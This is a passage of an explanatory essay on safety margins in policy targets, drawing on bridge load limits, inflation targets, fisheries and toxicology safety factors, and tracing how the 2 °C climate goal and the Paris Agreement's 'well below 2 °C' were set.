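# Safety Margins in Policy Targets: Setting a Goal Below the Point of Catastrophe

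## What does it mean to put a safety margin in a policy target?

A policy target is a number that a government, an agency or a group of states tries to reach or stay within, such as a temperature, a yearly catch of fish or a rate of inflation. When too much of something leads to disaster, policymakers can set the target at the point where they think disaster begins, or set it lower so that a mistake or a delay does no lasting damage. The gap between the target and that point is a safety margin. Engineers have used safety margins for well over a century, and fisheries managers, toxicologists, flood engineers and central bankers have their own versions. The best-known case in public policy is the goal of holding global warming to 2 °C. The question of where to set a target now also arises for the development of artificial intelligence, but nobody knows where disaster would begin, and there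 is no agreed way to measure the distance to it.

### The line, the limit, the target and the margin

Engineers estimate that a small road bridge would fail under a lorry of about 30 tonnes. The load at which it would actually fail is the *catastrophe line*, the level of a quantity beyond which catastrophic harm occurs, whether or not anyone knows where it is. Thirty tonnes is only the best estimate of that line. The highway authority puts up a sign forbidding anything over 10 tonnes. This is the *limit*, the level that a rule forbids anyone to exceed. A haulage firm with unreliable scales might load its lorries to 9 tonnes. This is its *target*, the level it aims for. Other firms may aim for 10 tonnes, since a target can equal the limit or lie below it.

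The *safety margin*, or buffer, is the deliberate gap between the target and either the best estimate of the catastrophe line or a limit that stands in for that line. The firm's target is 21 tonnes below the estimated breaking load and 1 tonne below the limit on the sign. If the builders happened to use better steel than anyone recorded, the extra strength isn't part of the margin, because nobody can plan on it. When a lorry crosses at 11 tonnes, the firm has *overshot* its target, but the bridge still stands.

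The reasoning behind the bridge's safety margin also applies to inflation targets, except that the danger lies below the target. The ECB (2025), the central bank of the euro area, commits itself to 2% inflation over the medium term. Its monetary policy strategy statement describes the gap between that target and zero as partly a safety margin against deflation, a sustained fall in prices. The ECB's *Why are stable prices important?* (2017) explains that people who expect prices to fall put off buying. Firms then lose sales and freeze wages or cut staff, demand falls further, and debts stay the same size while incomes shrink.

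Unlike a bridge's weight limit, zero inflation is not a point where slightly crossing the line is dangerous in itself. One month of slightly falling prices does no great harm; the trouble starts when people expect prices to keep falling. A lorry crossing the bridge at 5 tonnes is no less safe for being far below the limit, but the ECB regards inflation above 2% as just as undesirable as inflation below it. A post on the Banque de France's blog weighs the benefits of the buffer against the drawbacks of any inflation rate away from zero, such as more frequent price changes. Deflation is also not the only reason for the 2% target. In *Two per cent inflation target*, the ECB also mentions wages that rarely fall and differences between member countries.

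### Why aim short of the line?

One reason for a margin is that nobody knows exactly where the line is. Suppose the bridge's true breaking load could be anywhere between 20 and 40 tonnes, with every value equally likely. The best estimate is 30. If the authority sets the limit at 30 and a lorry of that weight crosses, the chance of collapse is one in two. Lowering the limit to 25 tonnes cuts the chance to one in four, and lowering it to 20 removes it under these assumptions, even though the best estimate is still 30. A policy that aims at the best estimate of a catastrophe line therefore has roughly even odds of crossing it.

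American fisheries law builds in a safety margin. Regulators first estimate an "overfishing limit" for a stock and then define a separate "acceptable biological catch". Under the federal guidelines, reproduced in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019), they must account for both the scientific uncertainty in the limit and the council's "risk policy" when they set this catch. Biologists can report how unsure they are about the stock, but somebody still has to decide how large a chance of overfishing is tolerable.

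Measurement error is a reason for a safety margin, just as uncertainty about the danger threshold is. If a price index overstates inflation by half a percentage point, a reading of 0.5% means that prices have already stopped rising. The ECB cites this bias as one reason for its buffer.

Imperfect control would call for a margin even if everyone knew exactly where the line was. A central bank can influence inflation but cannot keep it at an exact rate. Suppose that yearly inflation scatters around the target in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point (an invented figure, for illustration). With a target of zero, prices fall in half of all years. With a target of 1% they fall in about one year in six, and with 2% in about one year in forty-four. The real problem is harder because control gets worse near the danger. The ECB's main tool against weak prices is to cut interest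 rates, and below a certain floor further cuts stop making sense. Fisheries managers face a milder form of the problem, since boats may land more than the quota before anyone has counted the catch. NOAA Fisheries, in *Frequent Questions*, therefore gives scientific and management uncertainty as the reason for keeping the overfishing limit, the acceptable catch and the legal catch limit separate.

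The remaining reason is that actions take time to work. Motorists learn to stay three seconds behind the car in front, and *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) uses this rule as its clearest example of a safety factor. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres each second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, so if both cars then brake equally hard, any gap shorter than 45 metres ends in a collision. A slower driver who needs 2.5 seconds travels 75 metres. A two-second gap (60 metres) is therefore long enough only for the first driver, but a three-second gap (90 metres) is long enough for both. Clausen and Cantwell reconstruct the choice of three seconds similarly: two seconds leave too little room for how widely reaction times vary, and four add more safety than drivers need.

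A delay can sometimes be handled by acting earlier, without lowering the target. Suppose a reservoir rises 10 centimetres an hour and the sluice gates take five hours to open. The water will rise half a metre while the gates open, so the keeper can still aim for the top of the dam by starting to open them when the water is half a metre below it. A lower target is useful when the length of the delay is uncertain, or when the people in charge tend not to act until they have reached the target, and both are common in public policy.

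Environmental scientists have combined these considerations in the "planetary boundaries", a set of proposed limits on human pressure on nine natural processes. Carbon Brief's *Scientists issue stark warning as Earth passes into danger zone* describes the boundaries as a buffer before the thresholds themselves, which gives societies time to react and allows for doubt about where each threshold lies. It still helps to distinguish the reasons for a margin, because they have different remedies. Better science shrinks the part that covers uncertainty about the threshold, but not the part that covers missed targets, such as when a fleet overfishes its quota.

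### The engineer's factor of safety

Engineers usually express the gap as a ratio. A bridge that fails at 30 tonnes and carries at most 10 has a safety factor of 3. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) reports that the earliest use of the term in the Oxford English Dictionary comes from a manual of mechanics that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858, and that in the following decade the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. In the narrow engineering sense, a margin is a fixed amount rather than a ratio, such as the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. The bridge above has a margin of 20 tonnes as well as a factor of 3, but the two rules give different limits for a stronger bridge. If it fails at 60 tonnes, the factor allows lorries of 20 tonnes and the margin allows lorries of 40.

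What is the factor for? Hansson, a philosopher of technology, takes from the standard accounts of structural mechanics five sources of failure that it should cover:

- loads heavier than the designer foresaw;
- material worse than the designer foresaw;
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails;
- ways of failing that nobody knows about;
- human error, for instance in the design.

An engineer can weigh lorries and test samples of steel, then use probabilities to describe how loads and material strength vary. Even these probabilities are unreliable at the extremes, where disasters happen but data are scarce. Suppose that loads on the bridge average 10 tonnes with a standard deviation of 3 tonnes. Two standard curves, the gamma and the lognormal, fit such data about equally well. They put the chance of a load above 12 tonnes at 23% and 22%. For a load above 30 tonnes, which would break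 the bridge, the gamma curve gives about 1 in 400,000 and the lognormal about 1 in 20,000. The estimated risk of collapse differs twentyfold, and the engineer could not determine from any ordinary set of measurements which curve to use.

Hansson's argument goes further for the other three items on the list, which are mistakes in the theory or in its use. A calculation can hardly correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer fits the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be terrible. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) applies the same distinction, between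 variability that has probabilities and lack of knowledge, to toxicology. Toxicologists divide a dose that is harmless to animals by a safety factor to set an acceptable dose for people. Engineers and toxicologists seem to have developed these practices independently.

Some engineers object that a full probability analysis is in principle the better method and that safety factors are still used only because data are lacking. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, reply that neither method can do the other's job, because probabilities help to set priorities and factors guard against dangers whose probability cannot be meaningfully estimated. A harder objection is that a factor chosen to cover the unknown can look more protective than it is. Clausen and Cantwell invent a case in which the highest dose that leaves rats unharmed is 4 milligrams per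 kilogram of body weight, so the customary factor of 10 gives a "safe" human dose of 0.4 milligrams per kilogram. A statistical analysis of the same data puts the highest harmless human dose anywhere from about 0.15 to 33 milligrams per kilogram, so 0.4 might be far too strict or it might be too high. Margins can also create new dangers, which Clausen and colleagues call countervailing risks. For example, a 10-tonne limit on a bridge may lead heavier lorries to take a long detour past a school.

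I think Hansson's argument survives these objections in a limited form, which is that a margin should be wider than measured variation alone would justify, because measured variation never covers everything that can go wrong. The argument doesn't establish how much wider the margin should be.

### Harm that jumps and harm that grows

A safety margin assumes that there is a line to stay back from, and some dangers have one, or something close to it. Ecologists use the word "threshold" for the point where an ecosystem passes relatively quickly from one condition to another. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback* explains that a slight increase in disturbance near this point can cause a disproportionate change. Parts of the climate system may behave this way too. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023) describes the typical change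 at such a tipping point as abrupt, large and hard to reverse.

Other harms grow gradually. Each extra unit of noise or soot does some damage, and no single unit starts a disaster. Let *x* be the amount of some activity and 10*x* its benefit. Suppose first that harm is zero up to *x* = 8 and ruinous beyond it. With perfect knowledge and control, the best choice is 8, even if the benefit doubles to 20*x*. Now suppose that harm grows as *x*². The net benefit, 10*x* − *x*², is greatest at *x* = 5, and when the benefit doubles, the best choice moves to 10. The best target therefore depends on how much people value the activity relative to the damage when harm grows gradually, but on the position of the threshold when harm jumps.

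Asking how far below the line to set the target therefore makes sense for the first kind of harm but not for the second, which has no line to measure from. With steady harm, regulators have to ask at every level whether a little less would be worth the cost. British-style safety regulation has a rule of this kind, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). *Contributions to risk management* states that operators should adopt a risk-reducing measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule favours safety, but it sets no level at which operators can stop weighing cost against benefit. Treating steady harm as though it had a line does damage in practice, because everything below the supposed line then seems harmless.

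Uncertainty blurs the contrast somewhat. In the bridge example, the breaking load could be anywhere between 20 and 40 tonnes, so within that range each extra tonne on the sign adds five percentage points to the chance of collapse under a fully loaded lorry. Expected harm therefore rises smoothly, even though the actual harm would come all at once, and the authority has to weigh cost against risk. But unlike soot, the bridge still has a threshold that tests could find. If engineers learn that it fails at 38 tonnes, they can raise the limit and give up very little safety.

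### Three jobs for one number

A target can mark where danger begins, keep people at a distance from it, or give many parties one number to work with, however that number relates to danger. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) explains this last use with a puzzle from game theory. A dozen strangers will each win a million dollars if they all turn up at the same place in Paris at noon on Sunday, but they can't confer. Many would go to the Eiffel Tower because everyone expects everyone else to think of it, though a hundred other places would otherwise do just as well. Game theorists call such a solution a focal point.

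Another of their examples is the urban speed limit of 50 km/h in many European countries. Driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 51, so the limit doesn't mark a threshold of danger. A limit of 10 would make driving pointless and a limit of 100 would lead to too many deaths, but 47 or 53 would protect pedestrians about as well as 50. People chose 50 because it is round, and a single round number that every driver knows prevents more accidents than separate limits adjusted for each driver and car.

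A number can also keep a wide distance from danger and be nearly useless for coordination. For "novel entities", the planetary-boundaries term for synthetic chemicals and other new substances, researchers have proposed a boundary of zero, the widest possible margin, because they consider only the absence of these substances truly safe. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* objects that societies depend on these substances and will keep making them, and that a boundary of zero gives regulators no way to tell grave risks from slight ones. The ECB's 2% inflation target both keeps prices away from deflation and gives households and firms a common figure to plan with. But it doesn't mark a danger point, since nothing in particular goes wrong at 1.9%.

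What an overshoot means also depends on the number's job. If the number marks the catastrophe line, exceeding it means catastrophe. If it includes a margin, exceeding it uses up some of the protection, and the sensible response is to get back below it quickly. If it is mainly a focal point, it may remain as useful as before. Jaeger and Jaeger remark that the possibility of speeding is no argument against a speed limit. The effect of new evidence also depends on the job. If engineers find that the bridge fails at 24 tonnes rather than 30, the danger mark has to move at once, but the 10-tonne sign, which hauliers have planned around, can probably stay where it is.

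## Was the 2 °C climate goal a danger line, a buffer or a compromise?

In 2010, at a conference in Cancún, the world's governments agreed to keep global warming since pre-industrial times below 2 °C. The history mostly supports reading that number as a compromise, a round figure that diplomats could agree on. Many people have since taken it for the point where climate change becomes dangerous, and others have read it as a buffer before some worse point. Governments did add something like a buffer below 2 °C, but only in 2015, and they did not specify its size.

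### An economist's rough guess

The 2 °C figure goes back to William Nordhaus, an American economist who was then working at a research institute near Vienna on the cost of limiting carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. His model required a limit, but Nordhaus (1975) wrote in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* that he knew of nobody who had proposed one, so he looked at past temperatures. Global temperature had varied by about 5 °C in either direction between climatic regimes, and the 1970s were already near the warm end. Another 2 or 3 °C would make the planet warmer than it had been at any time in several hundred thousand years.

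Nordhaus thought the effects of CO2 should stay "well within" the natural range, which makes 2 or 3 °C a limit to stay well below rather than a target. He measured from the temperature of his own day, when the world had already warmed by a few tenths of a degree. In his model, he limited CO2 to a doubling, which would warm the planet by between 0.6 and 2.4 °C according to the studies he relied on. He ran the model again with a 50% and a 200% rise to see how much the choice mattered. He called this way of setting a standard "deeply unsatisfactory" and wasn't even sure that he had judged the right direction for CO2. When Jaeger and Jaeger were tracing the origin of the 2 °C figure in 2010, he told one of them that he had forgotten his part in it.

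Judging danger by past climates makes some sense, since today's plants, animals and coastlines took shape in them. But Jaeger and Jaeger point out that the natural range includes an ice-covered Europe and swings in sea level of more than 100 metres. A climate within that range can still be ruinous for eight billion people, and the argument does not show that disaster begins just outside it.

The next important proposal came in 1990 from an international advisory group on greenhouse gases. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) quotes the group's warning that more than 1 °C of warming might set off rapid, unpredictable responses and extensively damage ecosystems. The group called 2 °C an upper limit, beyond which it expected the risk of grave damage to rise quickly. Politicians adopted the 2 °C limit, and the warning about 1 °C was forgotten.

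### The German council's window

In 1992 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which commits them to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but doesn't define the word. The German government's advisory council on global change (WBGU) tried to define it in 1995, shortly before the convention's members held their first conference in Berlin. In *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), the council first decided what burden people and nature could tolerate, then calculated from that how much CO2 the world could still emit.

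For nature, the council used a "tolerable temperature window". It put Earth's average temperature at 10.4 °C in the last ice age and 16.1 °C in the last warm period before our own, and widened this range by half a degree at each end, to between 9.9 and 16.6 °C. The council put the 1995 global average at 15.3 °C, which left 1.3 °C before the upper edge. The world had already warmed by about 0.7 °C since pre-industrial times, so the upper edge was about 2 °C above the pre-industrial average.

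Without the added half degree, the same calculation leaves room for 0.8 °C of further warming and gives a limit of 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level. If the council had instead subtracted half a degree, as an engineer adding a safety margin would, the limit would have been 1 °C. The 2 °C figure therefore had a negative safety margin, because the council set the limit above its own estimate of the warmest climate in the record.

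The council drew its boundaries generously because it wanted to show the least that governments would have to do, without being accused of exaggerating. Even so, CO2 emissions had to fall almost to zero over the following centuries. A loose limit was the cautious choice for that argument, but it made the target less cautious when politicians later adopted the same number as the most warming they would allow.

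The window also limited the speed of warming, which later goals left out. The WBGU judged that the world economy could just bear climate costs of 5% of its output, and estimated that costs would reach that level if warming reached 0.2 °C per decade. The permitted speed fell towards zero as temperature approached the top of the window, because ecosystems would find it increasingly hard to adapt. The council therefore did not regard temperatures just below 2 °C as comfortable, and a world that warmed quickly to 1.9 °C would have broken its rules despite staying under the temperature limit.

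The people who proposed the window called all their numerical results "provisional" in a 1999 article, which the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of the 2 °C goal, quotes in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*. He also notes that the figures for past temperatures came from a single analysis published in 1987. The window could still be a sensible idea, but these points make it odd to treat 2 °C as a measured threshold.

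### From Brussels to Cancún

The European Union's environment ministers soon adopted the number, declaring in 1996 that global temperature should not rise more than 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. Jaeger and Jaeger give much of the credit to Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a physicist on the German council, who persuaded Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister. Other governments took longer to accept it. According to Carbon Brief, American diplomats reportedly had the figure removed from a draft statement of the G8 group of large economies as late as 2008.

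A year later the Copenhagen Accord referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. No scientific body with a mandate to speak for the field had expressed such a view. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN, may not prescribe policy, and Jaeger and Jaeger found no IPCC document that discussed the target. The Accord was not binding, and the conference only took note of it. In 2010 the Cancún Agreements made "below 2 °C" the official long-term goal. Governments also agreed to review the goal within a few years and to consider lowering it to 1.5 °C, which small island states in particular had been asking for.

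### The guardrail that "no longer works"

That review produced the most explicit official discussion of whether 2 °C was a danger line or a buffer. Between June 2013 and February 2015, government delegates met more than 70 experts, 30 of them from the IPCC, in what the UN called a structured expert dialogue. Delegates asked about 260 questions, and the two officials who ran the meetings condensed the answers into ten messages. UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) presents these messages and cautions that experts' remarks in the meetings should not take precedence over the IPCC's findings.

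In the fourth message, the facilitators concluded that the idea of a "guardrail", a warming limit below which everyone is fully protected, "no longer works". The world had then warmed by 0.85 °C, and the experts could already point to slower growth in wheat and maize yields, dying forests, damaged coral reefs and shrinking ice. The people affected could not adapt to some of these changes. The experts added that "safe" depends on a value judgement and on whose safety is meant, since the current temperature is unsafe for a village already suffering severe damage.

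The fifth message instead calls 2 °C a "defence line", an upper limit that governments should keep to strictly, while preferring less warming. The experts' comparison of warming levels explains this choice. At 4 °C, where the world was heading without new policies, they expected many risks to be high or very high, with little scope left for adaptation. One World Bank expert put the loss of available water at 20% with 2 °C of warming and 50% with 4 °C. Limiting warming to 2 °C would therefore prevent a great deal of harm, but coral reefs, Arctic sea ice and many poor communities would still face high or very high risk at that level.

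According to the tenth message, the experts thought the evidence on 1.5 °C was weaker, but they expected that up to half of the coral reefs might survive at that temperature and that more species could move fast enough to follow the climate they need. They didn't know whether the risk between 1.5 and 2 °C rose gradually or jumped at some point, as some evidence from the distant past suggested. The facilitators therefore wrote that governments might aim as far below 2 °C as possible and keep "a buffer zone" under it. In their closing remarks, they proposed restating the whole goal as a "defence line" or "buffer zone" instead of a guardrail.

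The UNFCCC report uses "defence line" and "buffer" almost as synonyms, but they rest on different arguments. The argument for a defence line is that if harm grows steadily below 2 °C, governments should prefer 1.7 °C to 1.9 °C because less harm occurs at 1.7 °C. This holds even without a hidden threshold. The argument for a buffer is that if harm may jump somewhere between 1.5 and 2 °C, governments should stay at 1.5 °C in case the jump comes early in that range. A finding that no jump exists would remove only the argument for a buffer.

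The dialogue also produced a reason for a margin that is unrelated to thresholds. Temperature is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for the danger, and it doesn't capture all the effects of CO2. The oceans become more acidic as they absorb the gas, and sea level keeps rising for centuries after the air has stopped warming. The facilitators suggested that governments could allow for these gaps by aiming for less than 2 °C of warming. A lower target is an imprecise correction, but it means negotiators don't have to agree on a separate limit for every kind of damage.

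In December 2015 the Paris Agreement committed governments to hold warming to "well below 2 °C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The wording resembles that of the tenth message, published seven months earlier, but the dialogue was not the only source of pressure. Darby reported in *2C warming goal is a ‘defence line’, governments told* that twenty vulnerable countries, including Bangladesh and the Philippines, had called for a tighter goal the week before the report came out. By the time of the Paris conference, more than a hundred countries supported 1.5 °C.

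### What is left of the buffer if the number was a compromise?

Just before the Paris conference, Knutti, Rogelj and other climate scientists in Zurich concluded in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment had ever justified 2 °C as a safe level of warming. They described the target as a political consensus on what policymakers at the time thought achievable and tolerable. They quoted the expert dialogue's passage on the defence line to support their case.

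Knutti and colleagues found little evidence for a single temperature threshold for the whole planet, and they add that if there is one, nobody knows at what temperature to expect it. Globally, average rainfall and the temperature of the hottest days change roughly in proportion to warming. Damage grows faster than that, but without a sudden jump at any particular temperature. The number of very hot days, for example, rises about sixfold in a world 1 °C warmer and more than twentyfold in one 2 °C warmer. Individual systems, such as an ice sheet or the sea ice in one region, may well have thresholds.

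Scientists had not located a catastrophe line above 2 °C, so governments could not have chosen the goal by stepping back from one, as some people have supposed they did. This rules out one version of the buffer reading. The German council's half degree is further evidence against that version, because the council added it on the wrong side for a buffer.

Other parts of this reading still hold. Knutti and colleagues observe that someone who wants to avoid risk would respond to uncertainty about catastrophic outcomes with a stricter target. This is the usual argument for a margin, and it requires only that a danger line may be within reach, even if nobody knows where it is. Their point about individual thresholds also supports the reading. A government that wants to save the Greenland ice sheet can sensibly ask how far to stay below the temperature at which the ice would be lost, even if that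 temperature isn't a threshold for the Amazon.

Mistakes with the climate are also hard to undo. Most of the warming would last for centuries after emissions stopped, unless people removed CO2 from the air on a huge scale. The experts in the dialogue explained that past emissions commit the world to little further warming. Delay is still risky because power stations, steelworks and politics are slow to change. A government that waited until warming reached 1.9 °C before it began replacing coal plants would almost certainly overshoot 2 °C.

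Governments can also add a buffer to a compromise later. If they treat 2 °C as a limit for reasons of their own, such as its familiarity, they can still choose a lower target so that errors don't carry them past the limit. I think this best describes what the Paris Agreement did, which was to keep the compromise figure as the limit and set the target somewhere below it.

Knutti and colleagues thought the argument over 1.5 or 2 °C mattered little in 2015, because both targets required the same first steps and governments were taking neither seriously enough. They were probably right about decisions made that year. The argument matters more as warming approaches both targets, because the amount of CO2 the world can still emit then depends heavily on which one it chooses.

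### How far is "well below"?

Neither the Paris Agreement nor any later decision officially defines "well below" 2 °C. Policy documents usually express it as a probability. A plan counts as keeping warming below 2 °C if it has, say, a 66% chance of doing so in climate models, which is the level the IPCC calls "likely". Because nobody can predict exactly how much a given amount of CO2 will warm the planet, such a plan must aim for a central estimate below 2 °C. The gap between that estimate and 2 °C is a safety margin, though the documents don't use that term.

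Lamboll and Rogelj (2026), in *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement’s limit of well below 2 °C*, calculated the size of the buffer. They used a simple climate model and the knowledge available when governments signed the agreement to calculate how high the middle estimate of warming peaks for each probability of staying under 2 °C.

| Chance of staying below 2 °C | Median peak warming | Implied margin |
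|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.83 °C | 0.17 °C |
| 83% | 1.63 °C | 0.37 °C |
| 90% | 1.54 °C | 0.46 °C |

A plan with a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2 °C still has a one-in-three chance of failing. Governments had already interpreted the Cancún goal of "below 2 °C" as requiring a 66% chance, so Lamboll and Rogelj argue that "well below" in the Paris Agreement must mean something stricter. At 90%, the target is hardly distinguishable from 1.5 °C. The choice of percentage therefore determines whether the agreement's 1.5 °C goal adds anything to its "well below 2 °C" goal.

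How the 2 °C goal is read also determines how much CO2 the world can still emit. Warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 people have ever released, so each limit corresponds to a fixed budget. Suppose that warming so far is 1.4 °C. The middle estimate may then rise by another 0.43 °C under the 66% reading, 0.23 °C under the 83% reading and 0.14 °C under the 90% reading. If other gases stay as they are, the remaining budget under the 83% reading is about half of that under the 66% reading, and under the 90% reading it is about a third.

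The IPCC's own budgets fall less steeply as the required probability rises. Its 2021 assessment allowed 1,150 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2020 for a 67% chance of staying below 2 °C, and 900 billion for an 83% chance. The difference equals about six years of global emissions at current rates. These percentages mainly cover uncertainty in how temperature responds to CO2. The IPCC lists other uncertainties separately, such as the effect of methane and other gases. A planner who counts more kinds of uncertainty has to cut the budget further for the same increase in probability.

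Lamboll and Rogelj's main concern is that a margin of this kind melts away. A little mathematics shows why. If possible outcomes form a bell curve with a standard deviation of *σ* degrees, the central estimate has to satisfy

*median* = 2 − *z* × *σ*

where *z* is about 0.41 for a 66% chance, 0.95 for 83% and 1.28 for 90%. With *σ* = 0.36 °C, the formula reproduces the figures in the table to within a few hundredths of a degree. Now suppose that by 2060 scientists have watched most of the warming happen and *σ* has fallen to 0.05 °C. A plan with a 90% chance of success may then aim for 1.94 °C. Nobody has changed the rule, but the target has crept up to the limit.

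When Lamboll and Rogelj repeated the calculation with the climate knowledge of 2021 instead of 2013, the median peak warming that gives a 90% chance of staying below 2 °C rose from 1.54 to 1.57 °C. For an 83% chance, it rose from 1.63 to 1.67 °C. They propose fixing the median itself, so that better science would change the emissions governments can allow but not the temperature they aim for. Existing readings of "well below" 2 °C, expressed as medians, put peak warming between 1.65 and 1.8 °C.

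The probabilities describe only how much the planet will warm, not how much harm each degree does or where the thresholds lie, so better knowledge of warming doesn't make 1.94 °C any safer. If 2 °C were the catastrophe line, the creep would not be a fault, because better knowledge would justify a smaller margin, as it does for a bridge. Lamboll and Rogelj rest their case against the creep mainly on the ordinary meaning of "well below", but I think the missing information about harm is at least as strong a reason.

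### Starting from the thresholds

Some scientists have tried to base limits on estimates of where the danger begins. To set planetary boundaries, researchers estimate the zone in which a threshold may lie and put the boundary at its safe end. For CO2, the boundary is 350 parts per million (ppm) and the zone of uncertainty extends to 450 ppm. This gives a safety margin of 50 ppm compared with a limit set at the zone's midpoint, 400 ppm. The air held about 280 ppm before industrialisation and more than 420 ppm by the middle of the 2020s. CO2 levels have therefore passed the boundary and most of the zone, so researchers can no longer rule out with any confidence that a threshold has been crossed, although this isn't proven.

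Knutti and colleagues explicitly contrast 2 °C with a boundary of this type. The German council would have come closer to such a boundary if it had moved the edge of its window in the other direction.

What temperature would the same rule give? The best-known estimates of climate tipping points come from David Armstrong McKay and colleagues, who reviewed the research in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022). For each part of the climate system they gave a best estimate of the warming at which it would tip, and a range. These are some of their figures:

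| Part of the climate system | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8–3.0 °C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1.0–3.0 °C |
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 1.0–2.0 °C |
| Abrupt thaw of northern permafrost | 1.5 °C | 1.0–2.3 °C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 2.0–6.0 °C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C | 1.4–8.0 °C |

By the best estimates, a limit of 2 °C is 1.5 °C below the tipping point for the Amazon and half a degree above the one for Greenland. Whether 2 °C contains a buffer therefore depends on which loss a government is trying to prevent. The ranges are also so wide that 2 °C could even be on the other side of these tipping points. The Atlantic circulation, which carries heat to northern Europe, might tip at 1.4 °C or not until 8 °C.

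Later work has lowered some of the figures. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* puts the best estimate for coral reefs at 1.2 °C. The experts of 2013–2015 rated the risk of losing the great ice sheets as moderate at 2 °C of warming, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues judged that the Greenland and West Antarctic sheets would both probably tip at less than that. In fairness to the older assessment, an ice sheet takes centuries or millennia to melt, so much of the ice may survive if warming falls back below the threshold soon enough. Coral reefs can die within about a decade, which leaves much less time for temperatures to fall.

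Applying the planetary-boundaries rule to these ranges would put the temperature limit at about 1 °C or slightly below. Several people have reached similar figures by different reasoning. The 1990 advisory group gave its first warning at 1 °C. In 2009 the climatologist Michael Mann wrote that risk-averse people would find it hard to accept a threshold for dangerous interference much above 1 °C. "Safe and just Earth system boundaries", published in 2023, proposed 1.5 °C as the safe limit for the climate system but 1 °C as the level that would protect people from significant harm.

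A 1 °C goal is the most likely to include a real safety margin, but the world has already passed 1 °C. Adopting it now would mean aiming to bring the temperature back down, which would require removing CO2 from the air for many decades after emissions had stopped.

Warming is also close to passing the 1.5 °C goal. The World Meteorological Organization put the average for 2024 at about 1.55 °C above the pre-industrial level, the first calendar year above 1.5 °C, and the average for 2025 at about 1.44 °C. A single year above 1.5 °C doesn't break the Paris goal, because scientists judge it by the average over about two decades to even out natural variation. Long-term warming caused by people had reached about 1.36 °C in 2024 and was rising by roughly 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate, it will pass 1.5 °C around 2030.

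The 1.5 °C goal would still apply after an overshoot. Lamboll and Rogelj treat it as requiring governments to keep the excess small and bring the temperature back down, though whether people would act on a target they had missed is uncertain. "Well below 2 °C" would then be the limit that had not yet been passed. If it means a peak between 1.65 and 1.8 °C, the world had about 0.3 to 0.45 °C left in 2024, which the current rate of warming would use up in eleven to sixteen years.

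## How large should the margin be?

The governments that signed the Paris Agreement could leave "well below" undefined for a decade, but a food factory, a fishing fleet or a dike builder needs a figure straight away. Regulators in those fields have had to find ways to set one, and their methods differ mainly in how much people have to know. Toxicologists divide by a fixed number, which requires almost no knowledge of the uncertainty. Fisheries managers choose an acceptable chance of crossing a limit, so they have to estimate how uncertain the limit is. Dutch flood engineers compare the cost of more safety with the losses it prevents, so somebody must also put a value on the disaster.

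### Dividing by a hundred

Toxicologists test a chemical on groups of animals at several doses and note the highest dose at which they see no harm. The encyclopedia article *Safety Factors* traces the next step to 1954, when Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing that dose by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. For the sweetener aspartame, the highest dose with no observed harm in animals was 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, so the acceptable intake is 40. A 70-kilogram adult may therefore take in 2.8 grams every day for life.

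The usual explanation of the factor of 100 today is ten times ten. People may be up to ten times as sensitive as the test animals, and some people may be up to ten times as sensitive as the average person. Earlier writers disagreed about what the factor covered. One list collected by Dourson and Stara (1983) adds the small number of animals in a study, the difficulty of estimating how much people eat, and the possibility that chemicals in the diet reinforce each other. If the factor has to cover all five equally, it allows a factor of only about 2.5 for each.

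Regulators still use a factor of 100 after seventy years, and later science partly supports it. Small animals process most chemicals faster for their weight than large ones, and the difference grows roughly with the fourth root of body weight. A person weighs about 280 times as much as a 250-gram rat, and the fourth root of 280 is about 4. Dividing the tenfold factor for differences between species by 4 leaves 2.5 for every other difference between rats and people. World Health Organization guidance from 2005 splits the tenfold factor this way and lets toxicologists replace either part with measurements for a particular chemical. For a 25-gram mouse, however, body size alone accounts for a factor of 7, which leaves little for other differences.

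The method's main weakness is the dose it starts from. Suppose a dose harms one animal in ten. A researcher who tests ten animals has a 35% chance of seeing no harm, while one who tests fifty has about a 0.5% chance. The smaller study is therefore more likely to yield a high "harmless" dose, and because the regulator divides both results by the same 100, it can lead to a laxer limit.

Regulators can correct for this with extra factors. Clausen and Cantwell list three: one for judging lifelong exposure from short experiments, normally below 10; one for missing kinds of data, from 1 to 100; and one for experts' other concerns, also normally below 10. These factors widen the margin where evidence is limited, but experts choose them by judgement, and the final figure still doesn't measure how likely harm is. A fixed factor makes most sense for an agency that has to rule on thousands of chemicals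 and knows little about each.

### Choosing a chance of crossing

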